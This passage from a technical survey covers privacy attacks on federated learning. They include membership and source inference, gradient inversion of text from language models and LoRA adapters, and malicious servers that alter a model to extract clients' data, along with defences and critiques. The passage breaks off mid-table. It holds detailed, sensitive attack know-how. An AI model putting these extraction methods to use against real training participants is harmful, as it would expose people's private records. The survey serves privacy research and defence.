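A high cosine or a low loss does not prove membership, because some records are easy for any model. The attacker needs to know what the value would have been if the client had not trained on the record. Shadow models can provide an estimate, but they need extra data and computing. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the server already has a set of suitable models, because in every round it receives updates from clients that did not hold the record. Their attack, FedMIA, assumes that no two clients share a record, and for each candidate it proceeds as follows:

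1. In each round, it computes the cosine between the record's gradient and every client's update. A second version uses the loss of every client's model instead.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the values of all the clients except the target, after removing any that are more than three standard deviations above the mean. An outlier of this kind would suggest that another client holds the record.
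3. It calculates how likely a value drawn from this distribution is to fall below the target's value.
4. It averages these probabilities over all rounds and labels the record a member if the average exceeds a threshold.

The score in round t is

Λₜ = Φ((Mₜ − μₜ) / σₜ)

where Mₜ is the target's cosine, μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the other clients' cosines, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the others average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the target has 0.005. The target is three standard deviations above the mean, so the score is 0.9987. If the client does not hold the record, its score is as likely to be low as high in any round, and the average should be about one half.

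A full likelihood-ratio test would also use the probability of the target's value if the client did train on the record. The server has no updates that it knows were computed from the record, so FedMIA tests only against non-membership. Zhu and colleagues call this a one-tailed likelihood-ratio test.

The rule for outliers in step 2 does nothing in the standard experiment with ten clients, because none of nine values can lie more than √8, or about 2.83, standard deviations above their mean. This probably does little harm, because if another client holds the record, its high value raises the mean and correctly makes the target look like a non-member.

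The table shows the percentage of members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. DermNet is a collection of photographs of skin diseases.

| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, DermNet | ResNet-18, DermNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a single model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cosine | 7.3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Gradient difference | 20.5 | 15.1 | 5.6 | 17.9 |
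| Series of losses | 25.3 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosine, averaged over rounds | 54.7 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 19.9 |
| FedMIA with losses | 53.8 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 35.6 |
| FedMIA with cosines | 67.0 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 31.8 |

These rates would make many accusations reliable. If the server tested 1,000 members and 10,000 non-members of the AlexNet federation on CIFAR-100, FedMIA with cosines would correctly accuse about 670 people and wrongly accuse about ten. The results also support Carlini's warning about averages. On DermNet with AlexNet, the series of losses had the highest AUC of all the attacks (0.94, against 0.87 for FedMIA with cosines), but found only about a third as many members at the low false-positive rate. But FedMIA barely improved on the series of losses on DermNet with ResNet-18, and it found at most 4.5% of members when the clients were fine-tuning an image generator.

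In the results above, all clients have a similar mix of images. When Zhu and colleagues gave each client mostly a few classes, FedMIA's share rose above 98%, and even the attack using the series of losses found about 96%. Part of this is trivial, because if a client holds photographs of only one disease, an attacker can rule out every photograph of another disease from its label alone. A high score on such a split does not show that the attack can do the harder task of finding out which of several patients with that disease are in the data.

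FedMIA became more effective as the number of clients grew, whereas Nasr's attacking client did worse in larger federations. In FedMIA, the server sees each client's update separately, so more clients give it a better basis for comparison. Secure aggregation stops FedMIA by hiding the separate updates. Zhu and colleagues consider the overhead of secure aggregation an obstacle to deployment, although the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues less than doubled the traffic.

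Zhu and colleagues also tested six defences that do not hide the updates and concluded that FedMIA was robust against them, but their scores only partly support this. For each defence, they varied the settings and summarised the trade-off between the model's error and the attack's success as an area, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. FedMIA with cosines did best against several defences, including added noise. But when clients trained AlexNet on both altered copies of their images and a selected part of their data, all six attacks had areas between 0.336 and 0.343, so FedMIA had almost no advantage over a loss threshold. They still found some leakage at settings that kept the model useful.

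### Which client, and which person

*Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an honest-but-curious server can often identify which client holds a training record. The server computes the loss of each client's model on the record and picks the client whose model has the lowest loss. The paper used Bayes' theorem to show that, under its assumptions, this client is the most likely owner. The server identified the right client up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

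The attack works whether clients send gradients, whole models, or only their predictions on a shared public dataset. Its success depends on how much each client's model overfits its own data, and this overfitting happens mainly when clients have different kinds of records. The attack also assumes that exactly one client holds the record, and that the server has already determined by other means that the record was used in training.

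Patients often have records at several hospitals, and someone looking for a particular patient is unlikely to have the exact record used in training. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore asked whether any of a person's data had been used. Their attacker has other samples from the same person, such as different photographs of a face, and needs only the model's predictions. One test counts the samples on which the final model's loss is below a threshold. The other adds up the losses on the person's samples after every round and counts how often the total fell from one round to the next. More falls suggest that the person's data are in the federation.

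Suri and colleagues tried the attacks on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.8 when the attacker knew the membership of only five writers, but an attacker who labelled everyone a member would already score 0.67 if half the people tested were members. The attacks did worse on lines from Shakespeare's plays, where the data of different subjects are almost indistinguishable.

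A model trained by the whole federation revealed much more about which writers were in the data than models that each organisation trained alone, and as much as a model trained on pooled data. Keeping the records separate therefore gave the writers no protection against this attack. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but also made the model less accurate.

In *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024) tried to find every client that had used a given person's data. Before federated training starts, the server trains its own models, half of them partly on samples from that person. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their internal representations of other samples from the same person. The server applies this classifier to each client's first update. Later rounds are less useful because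 every client starts from an averaged model that already reflects the person's data.

With ten clients, the attack's highest average accuracy over 50 people was 0.88. Li, Arazzi and colleagues present the method partly as a way for the server to check whether clients are using data they should not have. A differential privacy mechanism that covered all of a person's records lowered the attack's accuracy by 36% and the model's usefulness by 20%. Its privacy budget of ε = 22 is far too loose for the formal limit to constrain an attacker, so the noise might not hinder a better attack.

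### Servers and clients that interfere

A server that changes the model can avoid statistics almost entirely. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2024), by Pichler and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only one training step. The server adds a small module with ReLU activations to the network and sets its parameters so that the record in question activates it. The module's parameters then change if the client trains on that record and otherwise stay the same. The server compares the change with a threshold to infer membership. The module resembles the extra layer in Fowl's reconstruction attack, and a client could notice it just as easily.

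Clients can also interfere, although they control only what they upload. In *Find a Scapegoat* by Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), malicious clients craft their updates so that the shared model reveals more about which records other clients trained on. Mo and colleagues also propose a defence, but it only partly prevents the attack.

### Attacks with less to go on

Two attacks from 2026 need much less information. *Res-MIA* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) uses only the finished model's predictions, and needs neither other data nor an attack model. It repeatedly reduces a photograph's resolution and enlarges it again, and records how confident the model remains in the class it first predicted. After five steps, a CIFAR-10 photograph is a single colour. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki expected confidence to fall faster for photographs the model had trained on, because a model that has memorised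 a photograph relies more on its fine details.

The score is the average fall in confidence per step. The intermediate values cancel when the steps are added up:

S = (c₀ − c₅) / 5

Here c₀ is the model's confidence on the original photograph and c₅ its confidence on the coloured square. The score therefore measures how much more confident the model is on the photograph than on a square of the photograph's average colour, not how quickly its confidence falls between the two.

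Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki tested the attack on one federation of ten clients that trained a ResNet-18. Its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a threshold on confidence. It found 80% of members at a false-positive rate of 19%. At these rates, in a group with ten non-members for every member, only about 30% of the records it flagged would be members. They did not report how many members the attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so these results do not show whether it could identify any member with confidence.

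Lee and colleagues use gradient inversion to infer membership. They study computer chip inspection, where companies might train a shared model to outline the circuits in microscope images without revealing their designs. The attacker intercepts a client's update and has none of the client's images, but it has layouts from a widely available library of standard circuits. It runs a gradient-matching search twice, once with a layout from a chip's metal layer as the label and once with a layout from the diffusion layer. It then compares each reconstruction with the layout used as its label. Lee and colleagues expect a closer match when the client trained on that kind of circuit.

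In their tests, two clients each held 50 synthetic microscope images and trained for 200 rounds of FedAvg. The attack distinguished metal from diffusion layers and 32-nanometre from 90-nanometre technology, although the difference in image quality was much clearer when the client had trained on metal layers. This tells a competitor what kind of chip the client works on, which may be valuable, but it is closer to property inference than to determining whether a particular image was in the training data. The attack is called "data-free" because it needs no private images, but it still needs the library layouts to supply the labels it compares.

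### Defending together

Many defences reduce overfitting in the finished model, but an attacker who has kept earlier versions can still use those versions. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified a further problem when only some clients defend themselves. A defended client's records may become hard to tell from records that no client used in training. But the model still responds differently to the other clients' records, because those clients train in the ordinary way, so an attacker can more easily tell the defended client's records from theirs.

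Their method, CoFedMID, lets a group of clients defend themselves jointly. It could suit several hospitals under one administration, or one person's devices. The method has three parts:

- **Fewer records.** In each round, each client trains only on some classes. The group divides the classes with as little overlap as possible, so that together its members still cover them all, and they use fewer records as training goes on. The model therefore sees each record less often and memorises less.
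- **Compensation.** Leaving out records lowers the model's accuracy, especially in a large group. Each client therefore brings back the records that contribute most, while preventing the model from becoming too confident about them.
- **Cancelling noise.** Clients add noise to their updates that cancels out when the server combines the group's updates, much as the masks do in secure aggregation.

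Clients have to coordinate because the shared model would miss any classes that one client left out on its own, and noise that one client added on its own would not cancel. Bai, Liu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets against seven attacks that use the model's history. It made the attacks much less effective, with what the researchers describe as a small loss of accuracy. The clients have to trust one another, since the method assumes that they all follow the agreed plan. Unlike differential privacy, the method gives no provable limit on what a new attack could find.

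## Attacks on text and on fine-tuned large models, 2022 to 2026

Google first tried federated learning on a phone keyboard, but most research on reconstruction has used photographs. Text is harder to recover by gradient matching, because words cannot change gradually as pixels can. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). It then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Zhu, Liu and Han adjusted the embeddings as if they were pixels and then replaced each one with the nearest real token. Small errors matter more here than in images, because a slightly wrong embedding can give an unrelated word. The search also tends to find the right words in the wrong order.

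The fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, because a computer can test 50,000 tokens one by one, while there are too many possible photographs to list. The test is easy with the embedding layer's gradient, which directly shows which tokens the text contains, as in the attack by Melis and colleagues on Yelp reviews. The gradients of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, reveal the tokens less directly but, under some conditions, just as completely.

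### Using a language model as the prior

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2 to put the words in order. It adjusts the embeddings to match the client's gradient, then tries random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase. It keeps a rearrangement that lowers a weighted sum of the gradient distance and the perplexity, which is high when GPT-2 gives a text a low probability. For example, "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" may have similar gradients, but the first has a much lower perplexity.

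The researchers tested LAMP on BERT, a Google language model, as it learned to sort sentences into two classes. They scored the reconstructions from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the original and the reconstruction share, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. On single sentences of about five to nine words, LAMP scored 89.6 and 51.9, against 78.9 and 10.2 for TAG, a 2021 attack without a language model. Removing GPT-2 from LAMP barely changed ROUGE-1 but cut ROUGE-2 to 26.6, so GPT-2 mainly helped with word order.

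Longer texts and larger batches were much harder to reconstruct. LAMP scored 64.7 and 16.3 on single film reviews of about 14 to 27 words, but at most 35.1 and 4.2 on batches of four reviews. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) tested a later attack, GRAB, under more constrained conditions, including dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In the paper's two-sentence example, GRAB recovered more word pairs and longer passages than earlier attacks.

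Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, did not match gradients at all. Their attack, FILM, has three steps:

1. It lists the words in the batch from the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient.
2. It builds a sentence from these words, one at a time. At each step it keeps the few dozen partial sentences that the shared model rates most probable.
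3. It reorders phrases and words to lower a score that combines perplexity with the length of the sentence's gradient.

FILM recovered large parts of sentences, in batches of up to 128, from a GPT-2 model being trained on Wikipedia articles or Enron emails. Unlike most attacks on images, FILM became stronger as the model trained, because the model memorised its training text. On Wikipedia text, fine-tuning raised the average ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest matching sequence of words, by almost 30%.

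But FILM can produce false details where it cannot recover the real ones, as can the image generators used in gradient matching. One sentence in a batch of 16 was about a man who died in a plane crash in 1959 on the way to Bangui. The reconstruction included the plane crash, but dated it to 2015 and gave the destination as "Guadalcanal, Puerto Rico". When Gupta and colleagues ran the search 100 times on such batches, it recovered a substantial part of about 34% of the sentences, but only 7% of the 100 outputs were that good, and an attacker would have to guess which ones were accurate. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) reran FILM to look for sensitive details in the text. The attack produced sentences that resembled the training data, but none contained those details. The paper suggests that the language model filled in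 plausible false ones from its earlier training.

Clients can block FILM's first step by leaving the embeddings unchanged during training, since they then have no embedding gradient to send. This barely affected GPT-2 when it was already trained on public text (its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.40 to 11.48), but a model trained from scratch did much worse (27.31 to 118.69).

### Testing every token against the gradient

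*DAGER* (2024) presents a passive attack that recovers whole batches of text exactly and does not need the embedding gradient. It uses the same factorisation that SPEAR applied to images. An attention layer begins by multiplying the token embeddings Z by a table of weights W to get the layer's "queries", Q = ZW. The gradient of W is then

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

so every column of the gradient is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, these mixtures fill only a thin slice of the space of possible embeddings. The slice, called the span of the gradient, normally contains every token in the batch. An unrelated embedding falls inside it with probability zero, apart from rounding errors.

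Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and a client's text contained "fever" (1, 0, 1) and "cough" (0, 1, 1). The gradient's columns might be (2, −1, 1), which is twice "fever" minus "cough", and (1, 1, 2), which is "fever" plus "cough". In every combination of the two embeddings, the third number equals the first plus the second. The embedding of "rash", (1, 1, 0), does not follow this pattern, so "rash" was not in the text.

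The attacker runs this check on every token at every position, then works out which tokens belong together. GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models are decoders, in which each position receives information only from earlier positions. The attacker can therefore start with one token, try each candidate for the next position, compute what would enter the second attention layer, and check it against that layer's gradient. Only correct beginnings pass, and the attacker extends them until the sentences end. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first check cut the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the 32 correct ones. The result is exact because the attacker chooses from a finite list instead of approaching an answer gradually.

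In encoders such as BERT, every position receives information from the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences. The number of combinations grows too fast for this to be practical with large batches. The table lists ROUGE-2 scores on film reviews.

| Model | Attack | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LAMP | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
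| GPT-2 | DAGER | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| BERT | LAMP | 16.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| BERT | DAGER | 100.0 | 96.5 | 50.1 | 11.4 |

On decoders, the attack is limited by the total number of tokens in a batch, and the limit rises with the size of the model's embeddings. With GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, ROUGE-1 on film reviews fell from 98.0 at a batch size of 32 to 2.8 at 64. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, the attack still scored 99.7 at a batch size of 128, though each batch took more than two hours. One long text is no harder to recover than many short ones, provided the total stays under the limit. The attack recovered a 512-token passage from a court case perfectly, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 score of 10.1.

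### What changes with small adapters

Few clients can train all the parameters of a large language model, so they usually start from a pretrained model and train small additions. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight table W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W + B · A

A reduces each input from d numbers to r, called the rank, and B expands the result back to d. With d = 768 and r = 4, a client sends gradients for 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, about 1% as many. Other adapters insert small trainable layers between the existing ones.

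Researchers expected LoRA to protect the data to some extent. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes how sending fewer numbers leaves less for an attacker to exploit. Clients who use LoRA also normally leave the embeddings unchanged, which stops FILM. Attacks that test the span are limited because each table of adapter gradients contains only r mixtures of the token embeddings, where r is the LoRA rank. If a text has 16 tokens and the rank is 4, four mixtures cannot span 16 embeddings, so the true tokens fail the test along with the false ones.

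The protection therefore depends on the rank. *DAGER* reports ROUGE scores of 94 to 95 with LoRA at rank 256, which it calls standard for LLaMA-2. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, give the usual range of ranks as 1 to 64, and found that the attack's recovery of 16-token texts dropped sharply at ranks below 16. Meerza and colleagues try to overcome this limit with a passive attack. It searches for embeddings as gradient matching does, but penalises movement in directions on which the adapter gradients give no information. It then assigns tokens to positions one at a time by comparing gradients. They tested it on encoders, decoders and encoder-decoder models, with batches of up to 128 and two kinds of federated adapter, and report better recovery than seven earlier attacks.

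A malicious server can avoid the limit by corrupting the pretrained model that clients download. In the attack by Sami and colleagues, the server adds a large marker to each position's embedding and sets the other weights so that the text passes through the layers almost unchanged. It arranges the LoRA tables so that one token dominates the gradient of each column of B. With a rank of 4, the server can then recover four tokens per layer, or a 16-token text from four layers. Recovery was perfect or nearly perfect with RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on five sets of texts. The server recovered 98% to 100% of the tokens at a batch size of 8, and 42% to 52% at a batch size of 64. The corrupted model is useless for the clients' task, but the attack needs only one round, so a client may notice too late.

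*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroImprint, an attack by a malicious server that works when clients fine-tune with Adam, as they usually do. Adam bases each step on running averages of past gradients, so after many steps the server can no longer tell from the update what any one record contributed. To avoid this, the server alters one adapter, next to the embedding layer, so that each training text activates its own neuron and each neuron changes at most once. The past averages then have no effect on that neuron, and the server can calculate the text's embeddings from the change. The layer after the adapter cancels the adapter's output, which leaves the model's performance intact.

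In tests on four language models, with texts that included questions about medical records, NeuroImprint recovered the meaning of 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning texts closely. It also works under secure aggregation. The server needs public texts similar to the clients' own to set up the neurons, and a client might find the repeated rows in its adapter's output layer by comparing the adapter with an ordinary one.

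### Adapted image models

Clients can also use LoRA to fine-tune vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, much as language models process tokens. Guo and colleagues recovered small images from LoRA gradients fairly well but full-size ImageNet photographs poorly. They also found that smaller pretrained models leaked less.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* finds that reconstructions can be poor because the attack often recovers the right patches but puts them in the wrong places. LoRA normally leaves the model's position information unchanged, so its gradients do not show where each patch belongs. In the paper's attack, the server adds trainable position parameters to every layer, and the clients send back the gradients of those parameters. For single CIFAR-10 images and a small vision transformer, this raised the PSNR of Jeon's generator-based attack from 15.77 to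 25.91 decibels and its SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. PSNR rose from 11.71 to 19.54 on portraits and from 9.04 to 20.78 on photographs of cars. With the rank lowered to 16, the advantage was still more than ten decibels.

The paper calls this server honest-but-curious because the server announces the architecture, and the added parameters may improve the model. But Geiping's definition of the term rules out an architecture altered to suit the attack. The results suggest that LoRA does hide a good deal about images when the architecture is not altered in this way.

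### Membership inference by projection

The span test can also show whether a whole text was in a batch. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, argue that earlier membership attacks work badly here. Fine-tuning takes only a few passes over the data, so the attacker has few rounds to observe, and the gradients of different texts are too similar for cosine tests. Their passive attack, ProjRes, uses one client's gradient from one round. The server passes the candidate text x through the model and records the embedding f(x) that enters the adapter. It then projects f(x) onto the span S of the adapter's gradient, which gives the closest point in S, and measures what is left over:

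r = ‖f(x) − proj_S f(x)‖₁

The server labels the text a member if r is below a small threshold, such as 0.01. In the three-number example, "fever" has a residual of 0 and "rash" has a residual of 2.

The next table gives the AUC for 30 clients that trained adapters half as wide as the model's embeddings, with batches of 16 texts.

| Model | CoLA (short sentences) | SST (film review sentences) | Yelp (tips) | IMDB (long film reviews) |
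|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.867 |

The best of seven earlier attacks, including FedMIA, reached AUCs between 0.54 and 0.75. ProjRes did worse on long texts because more tokens fill more of the space, so non-members also lie close to the span. On Qwen2.5-14B with short texts, its AUC stayed at 1.000 up to a batch size of 64. At a batch size of 1,024, it was 0.958 for LoRA and 0.637 for the narrower of two adapters.

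The LoRA result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, however. The LoRA tables in that test had 2,560 neurons, 40 times the top of the usual range for the rank according to Sami and colleagues. At a rank of 16 or 64, a batch of 16 sentences would usually have far more tokens than the gradient has mixtures, and the test should fail in that case. Deng and colleagues also used only 100 members and 100 non-members in each evaluation. They found no false positives at a threshold of 0.01, but with so few non-members the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%, so the results cannot establish performance at a rate of 0.1%.

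### Model size, local steps and noise

Experiments disagree about whether larger models leak more. Balunović and colleagues recovered more words from TinyBERT than from the larger BERT on short sentences (93.9 against 89.6), but wider embeddings clearly help an attacker who uses the span test. *DAGER* recovered single texts with scores above 99 from LLaMA-3 with 70 billion parameters, the largest model it tested, but this does not show what small adapters on such a model would reveal. When Deng and colleagues measured the computing resources their attack needed, their hardware could run only the first two layers of their two largest models.

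Researchers have tested the effect of local training less than that of batch size. *DAGER* applied its attack to a GPT-2 client that trained on 16 film reviews in batches of four for ten passes, or 40 steps. ROUGE-1 was 95.4 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 84.2 at 0.0005. This client trained the full model, and the tests used a fixed learning rate rather than Adam. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* tested LoRA on images with up to eight steps over 16 images. At that setting, the added position parameters gave a PSNR of only 13 to 14 decibels. Deng and colleagues tested only clients that send the gradient of one step.

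There is even less evidence on differential privacy, which *DAGER* leaves to future work. Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2 with clipping and noise and measured how many of a batch's words FILM's first step recovered. Without noise, it recovered all of them, and the model's perplexity was 11.46. It recovered 49% at ε = 15, with a perplexity of 11.98, and 17% at ε = 10, with a perplexity of 12.86. At ε = 1 it recovered none, but perplexity rose to 16.31. Differential privacy therefore prevented most of the word recovery in this attack, even with a budget too loose to give a useful formal guarantee.

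Deng and colleagues describe ProjRes as effective under strong differential privacy, but their measurements contradict this. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduced its AUC on BERT to between 0.52 and 0.58, and cut the model's accuracy from about 91% to 51%. With noise of 0.01, accuracy was 84% and the AUC at a batch size of 16 was still 0.86. When clients instead set the smallest 90% of their gradient entries to zero, the AUC at that batch size fell to 0.55 and the model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the AUC for single texts remained 0.95.

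For images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* found that noise of 0.01 reduced the improved attack's SSIM from 0.79 to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 reduced it to 0.03, while clipping alone had almost no effect. Of these three sets of noise experiments, only Gupta and colleagues' gives a privacy budget, and that budget applies to single training records rather than a client's whole dataset.

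## Whether the attacks work under realistic conditions

Most of the strong results on images come from conditions that favour the attacker, in which the client sends the gradient of one small batch, the network has fresh random weights, or the server has information that the protocol does not give it. Since 2021, researchers have disputed how much of the threat remains without these advantages, mainly for gradient matching by an honest-but-curious server. Both sides presented their evidence at USENIX Security in August 2025.

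### Doubts about the early experiments

In 2021 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that the strongest gradient inversion attacks of the time relied on the client's batch-normalisation statistics and the labels of its images, which an ordinary server may not have. The attacks did much worse without them. Du and colleagues later added that clients do not normally have to upload the batch-normalisation statistics, and that engineers can easily replace batch normalisation with another method.

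*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (2022) examined the settings of 48 papers on attacks against federated learning, covering both attacks that corrupt the model and attacks that extract data. The attacks targeted convolutional networks in 41 papers and classifiers in 46. The most common data were handwritten digits (27 papers) and small CIFAR photographs (22). Only eight papers came with public code. By the review's criteria, every paper either made an unrealistic assumption or had a flaw in its evaluation.

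Some attacks worked only on batches of fewer than eight records, or on one record at a time. Training on such small batches is less stable and uses more of a phone's limited computing power. Other attacks needed the same malicious client to take part in many consecutive rounds, more than 50 in Hitaj's case. But a phone service may pick about 100 devices per round from a huge population. If it picks them at random from a million phones, each phone will take part on average once in 10,000 rounds.

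These counts describe how researchers tested the attacks, but they don't measure how much the settings changed the results. The 48 papers do not include Yin's 2021 attack on batches of up to 48 photographs, so the criticism about batch size was already partly out of date.

### Clients that train on many batches

Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, ran nine attacks on simulated clients that trained with FedAvg. In the easier setting, 100 clients held about 500 CIFAR images each and made one pass over them in batches of ten. When an attack did well, they also tested it on clients with ten times as much data, batches of 50, or five passes over the data.

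The attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, its successor iDLG and the Cocktail Party attack all failed even in the easier setting, where clients held less data. Geiping's attack produced a few vaguely recognisable images in that setting, but only blocks of colour when clients held more data. DLF, an attack designed for clients that take several local steps, recovered clear images only when each client held about 50 images and the model had a single hidden layer. That model reached 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for a ResNet-18, so few engineers would choose it.

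Li's generator-based attack seemed to do better, and its images became clearer when clients had more data. This is suspicious, because more data should hide each image better. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the trained generator with an untrained one, the attack recovered nothing. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, and the attack still produced images similar to the client's as long as it knew the labels. The images came from the generator and the labels, with very little contribution from the gradient.

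Fowl's bins recovered clear images from a ResNet-18 in every setting, including five local passes. Guo and colleagues also found them reliable, recovering 60 images from a CIFAR-10 batch of 64 with 1,000 bins. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that none of the attacks could effectively breach clients' data in realistic settings, partly because a ResNet-18 with Fowl's extra layers failed to learn. That failure does not protect clients, because a malicious server needs the altered model for only one round. A better reason for doubt is that the attack failed when a small convolutional network followed the extra layers, probably because the added weights made the gradients explode.

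Zhu and colleagues judged the images by eye and ran the attacks with the settings from the original papers. Their results therefore show that the published attacks fail when applied unchanged to ordinary FedAvg clients, but not whether they fail because the updates contain too little information or because the attacks search for it badly.

### The case that the threat is limited

Du and colleagues argue that gradient inversion is constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. They tested a pixel search with a smoothness prior and a search that uses a trained generator. On four CIFAR-10 images, the pixel search's LPIPS distance from the originals rose from 0.019 after one local step to 0.123 after two, past their 0.1 limit for a recognisable image. The generator-based attack exceeded that limit between two and four steps. When the client instead took each step on a different batch of four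 images, the pixel search failed after three batches. Whether the attacker knew the client's batch size and other settings made almost no difference (0.143 against 0.145 after ten batches).

Larger batches had a similar effect. The table shows how often the attacks recovered CIFAR-10 images from a single gradient, counting an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 18 decibels and its LPIPS was below 0.1. The most exposed image is the easiest one in the batch to recover.

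| Batch size | Images recovered, pixel search | Most exposed image recovered, pixel search | Images recovered, generator | Most exposed image recovered, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 95% | 48% | 83% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 26% | 88% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% | 5% | 55% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 9% |

These figures suggest that some images in a batch leak much more than others, although Du and colleagues defend their use of average scores by citing the same figures as evidence that the images leak to a similar degree. At a batch size of 20, the attacks recovered about one image in 20 overall, but they recovered the most exposed image about half the time. With the generator, the most exposed image remained at some risk even in a batch of 100.

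The model's stage of training also affected how well the attacks worked. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds each, ran Geiping's attack in every round, and found that all nine were most vulnerable early on. Against VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. To explain this, they measured how sharply the gradient changes when the image changes slightly. The gradient changes gently early in training, which makes it easier to search for the original image, but later it changes so abruptly that the search gets stuck.

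Some network designs leak more than others. Many modern networks have skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers. Removing any one of these from a ResNet made the attack less effective, especially near the input. In GoogLeNet, matching the gradient of a single block with 2.27% of the parameters gave better reconstructions than matching the whole gradient, with an LPIPS of 0.088 compared with 0.205 (lower is better). Du and colleagues explain that the full gradient is much harder to match. This fits their conclusion that attacks are fragile, but it also means an attacker can do better by ignoring most of the gradient.

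Du and colleagues tested changes that clients often make to their gradients anyway, mainly to save bandwidth. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, rounding each entry to two bits (quantisation) stopped the attacks and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 5%, even though the victim had only ten images and took one step, which favoured the attacker. Adding noise also stopped the attacks, as did sending only the largest entries (sparsification) in most tests, but clipping did not. However, the study set a loose standard for a successful defence, accepting an accuracy loss of up to 30%.

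### FedLeak's reply

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly, whereas researchers had often blamed such failures on different images sharing a gradient. When they attacked single small images with iDLG, the search stalled while the gradient of its reconstructed image was still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's. Adding heavy noise to the true image moved its gradient by less than 0.1, so the stalled search was further from the client's gradient than a noisy copy of the right image would have been. Restarting the search or temporarily enlarging its steps did not help much.

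They then worked out when a step of the search brings the invented image x′ closer to the client's image x. Under their conditions,

‖x − x′ₙₑₓₜ‖² < (1 + η²L − 2ημ) · ‖x − x′‖²

where η is the step size. The number μ is large when the step points well towards x, and L is large when the gradient distance changes steeply. The step is certain to help only if η is less than 2μ/L. In earlier attacks, this limit was tiny and changed erratically, so no step size worked for long.

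Their attack, FedLeak, raises the limit in two ways:

- **Partial gradient matching** compares only the half of the gradient's entries that are largest in the invented image's gradient. These respond most to changes in the image, while the small entries mostly add noise.
- **Gradient regularisation** adds a penalty for steepness, so the search minimises D(x′) + λ‖∇D(x′)‖, where D is the gradient distance. Computing this exactly would take too long, so FedLeak estimates it by mixing the slopes at x′ and at a point close by.

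For batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, matching half of the entries gave a PSNR of 21.33 decibels, compared with 15.06 for matching all of them. Partial matching therefore accounts for much of the improvement. The evidence for the regularisation is weaker, because the paper lists the same five scores for five regularisation strengths as it does for five shares of matched entries.

To test the attack under realistic conditions, Fan and colleagues identified eight factors that affect success and took typical values from published applications and software libraries. The server had the client's learning rate and batch size but no batch statistics or similar images. The table gives PSNR in decibels for clients that took one local step on a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet. Each score is an average over attacks in six rounds, from the first to the 10,000th.

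| Data | FedLeak, batch of 16 | Best earlier attack, batch of 16 | FedLeak, batch of 64 | Best earlier attack, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
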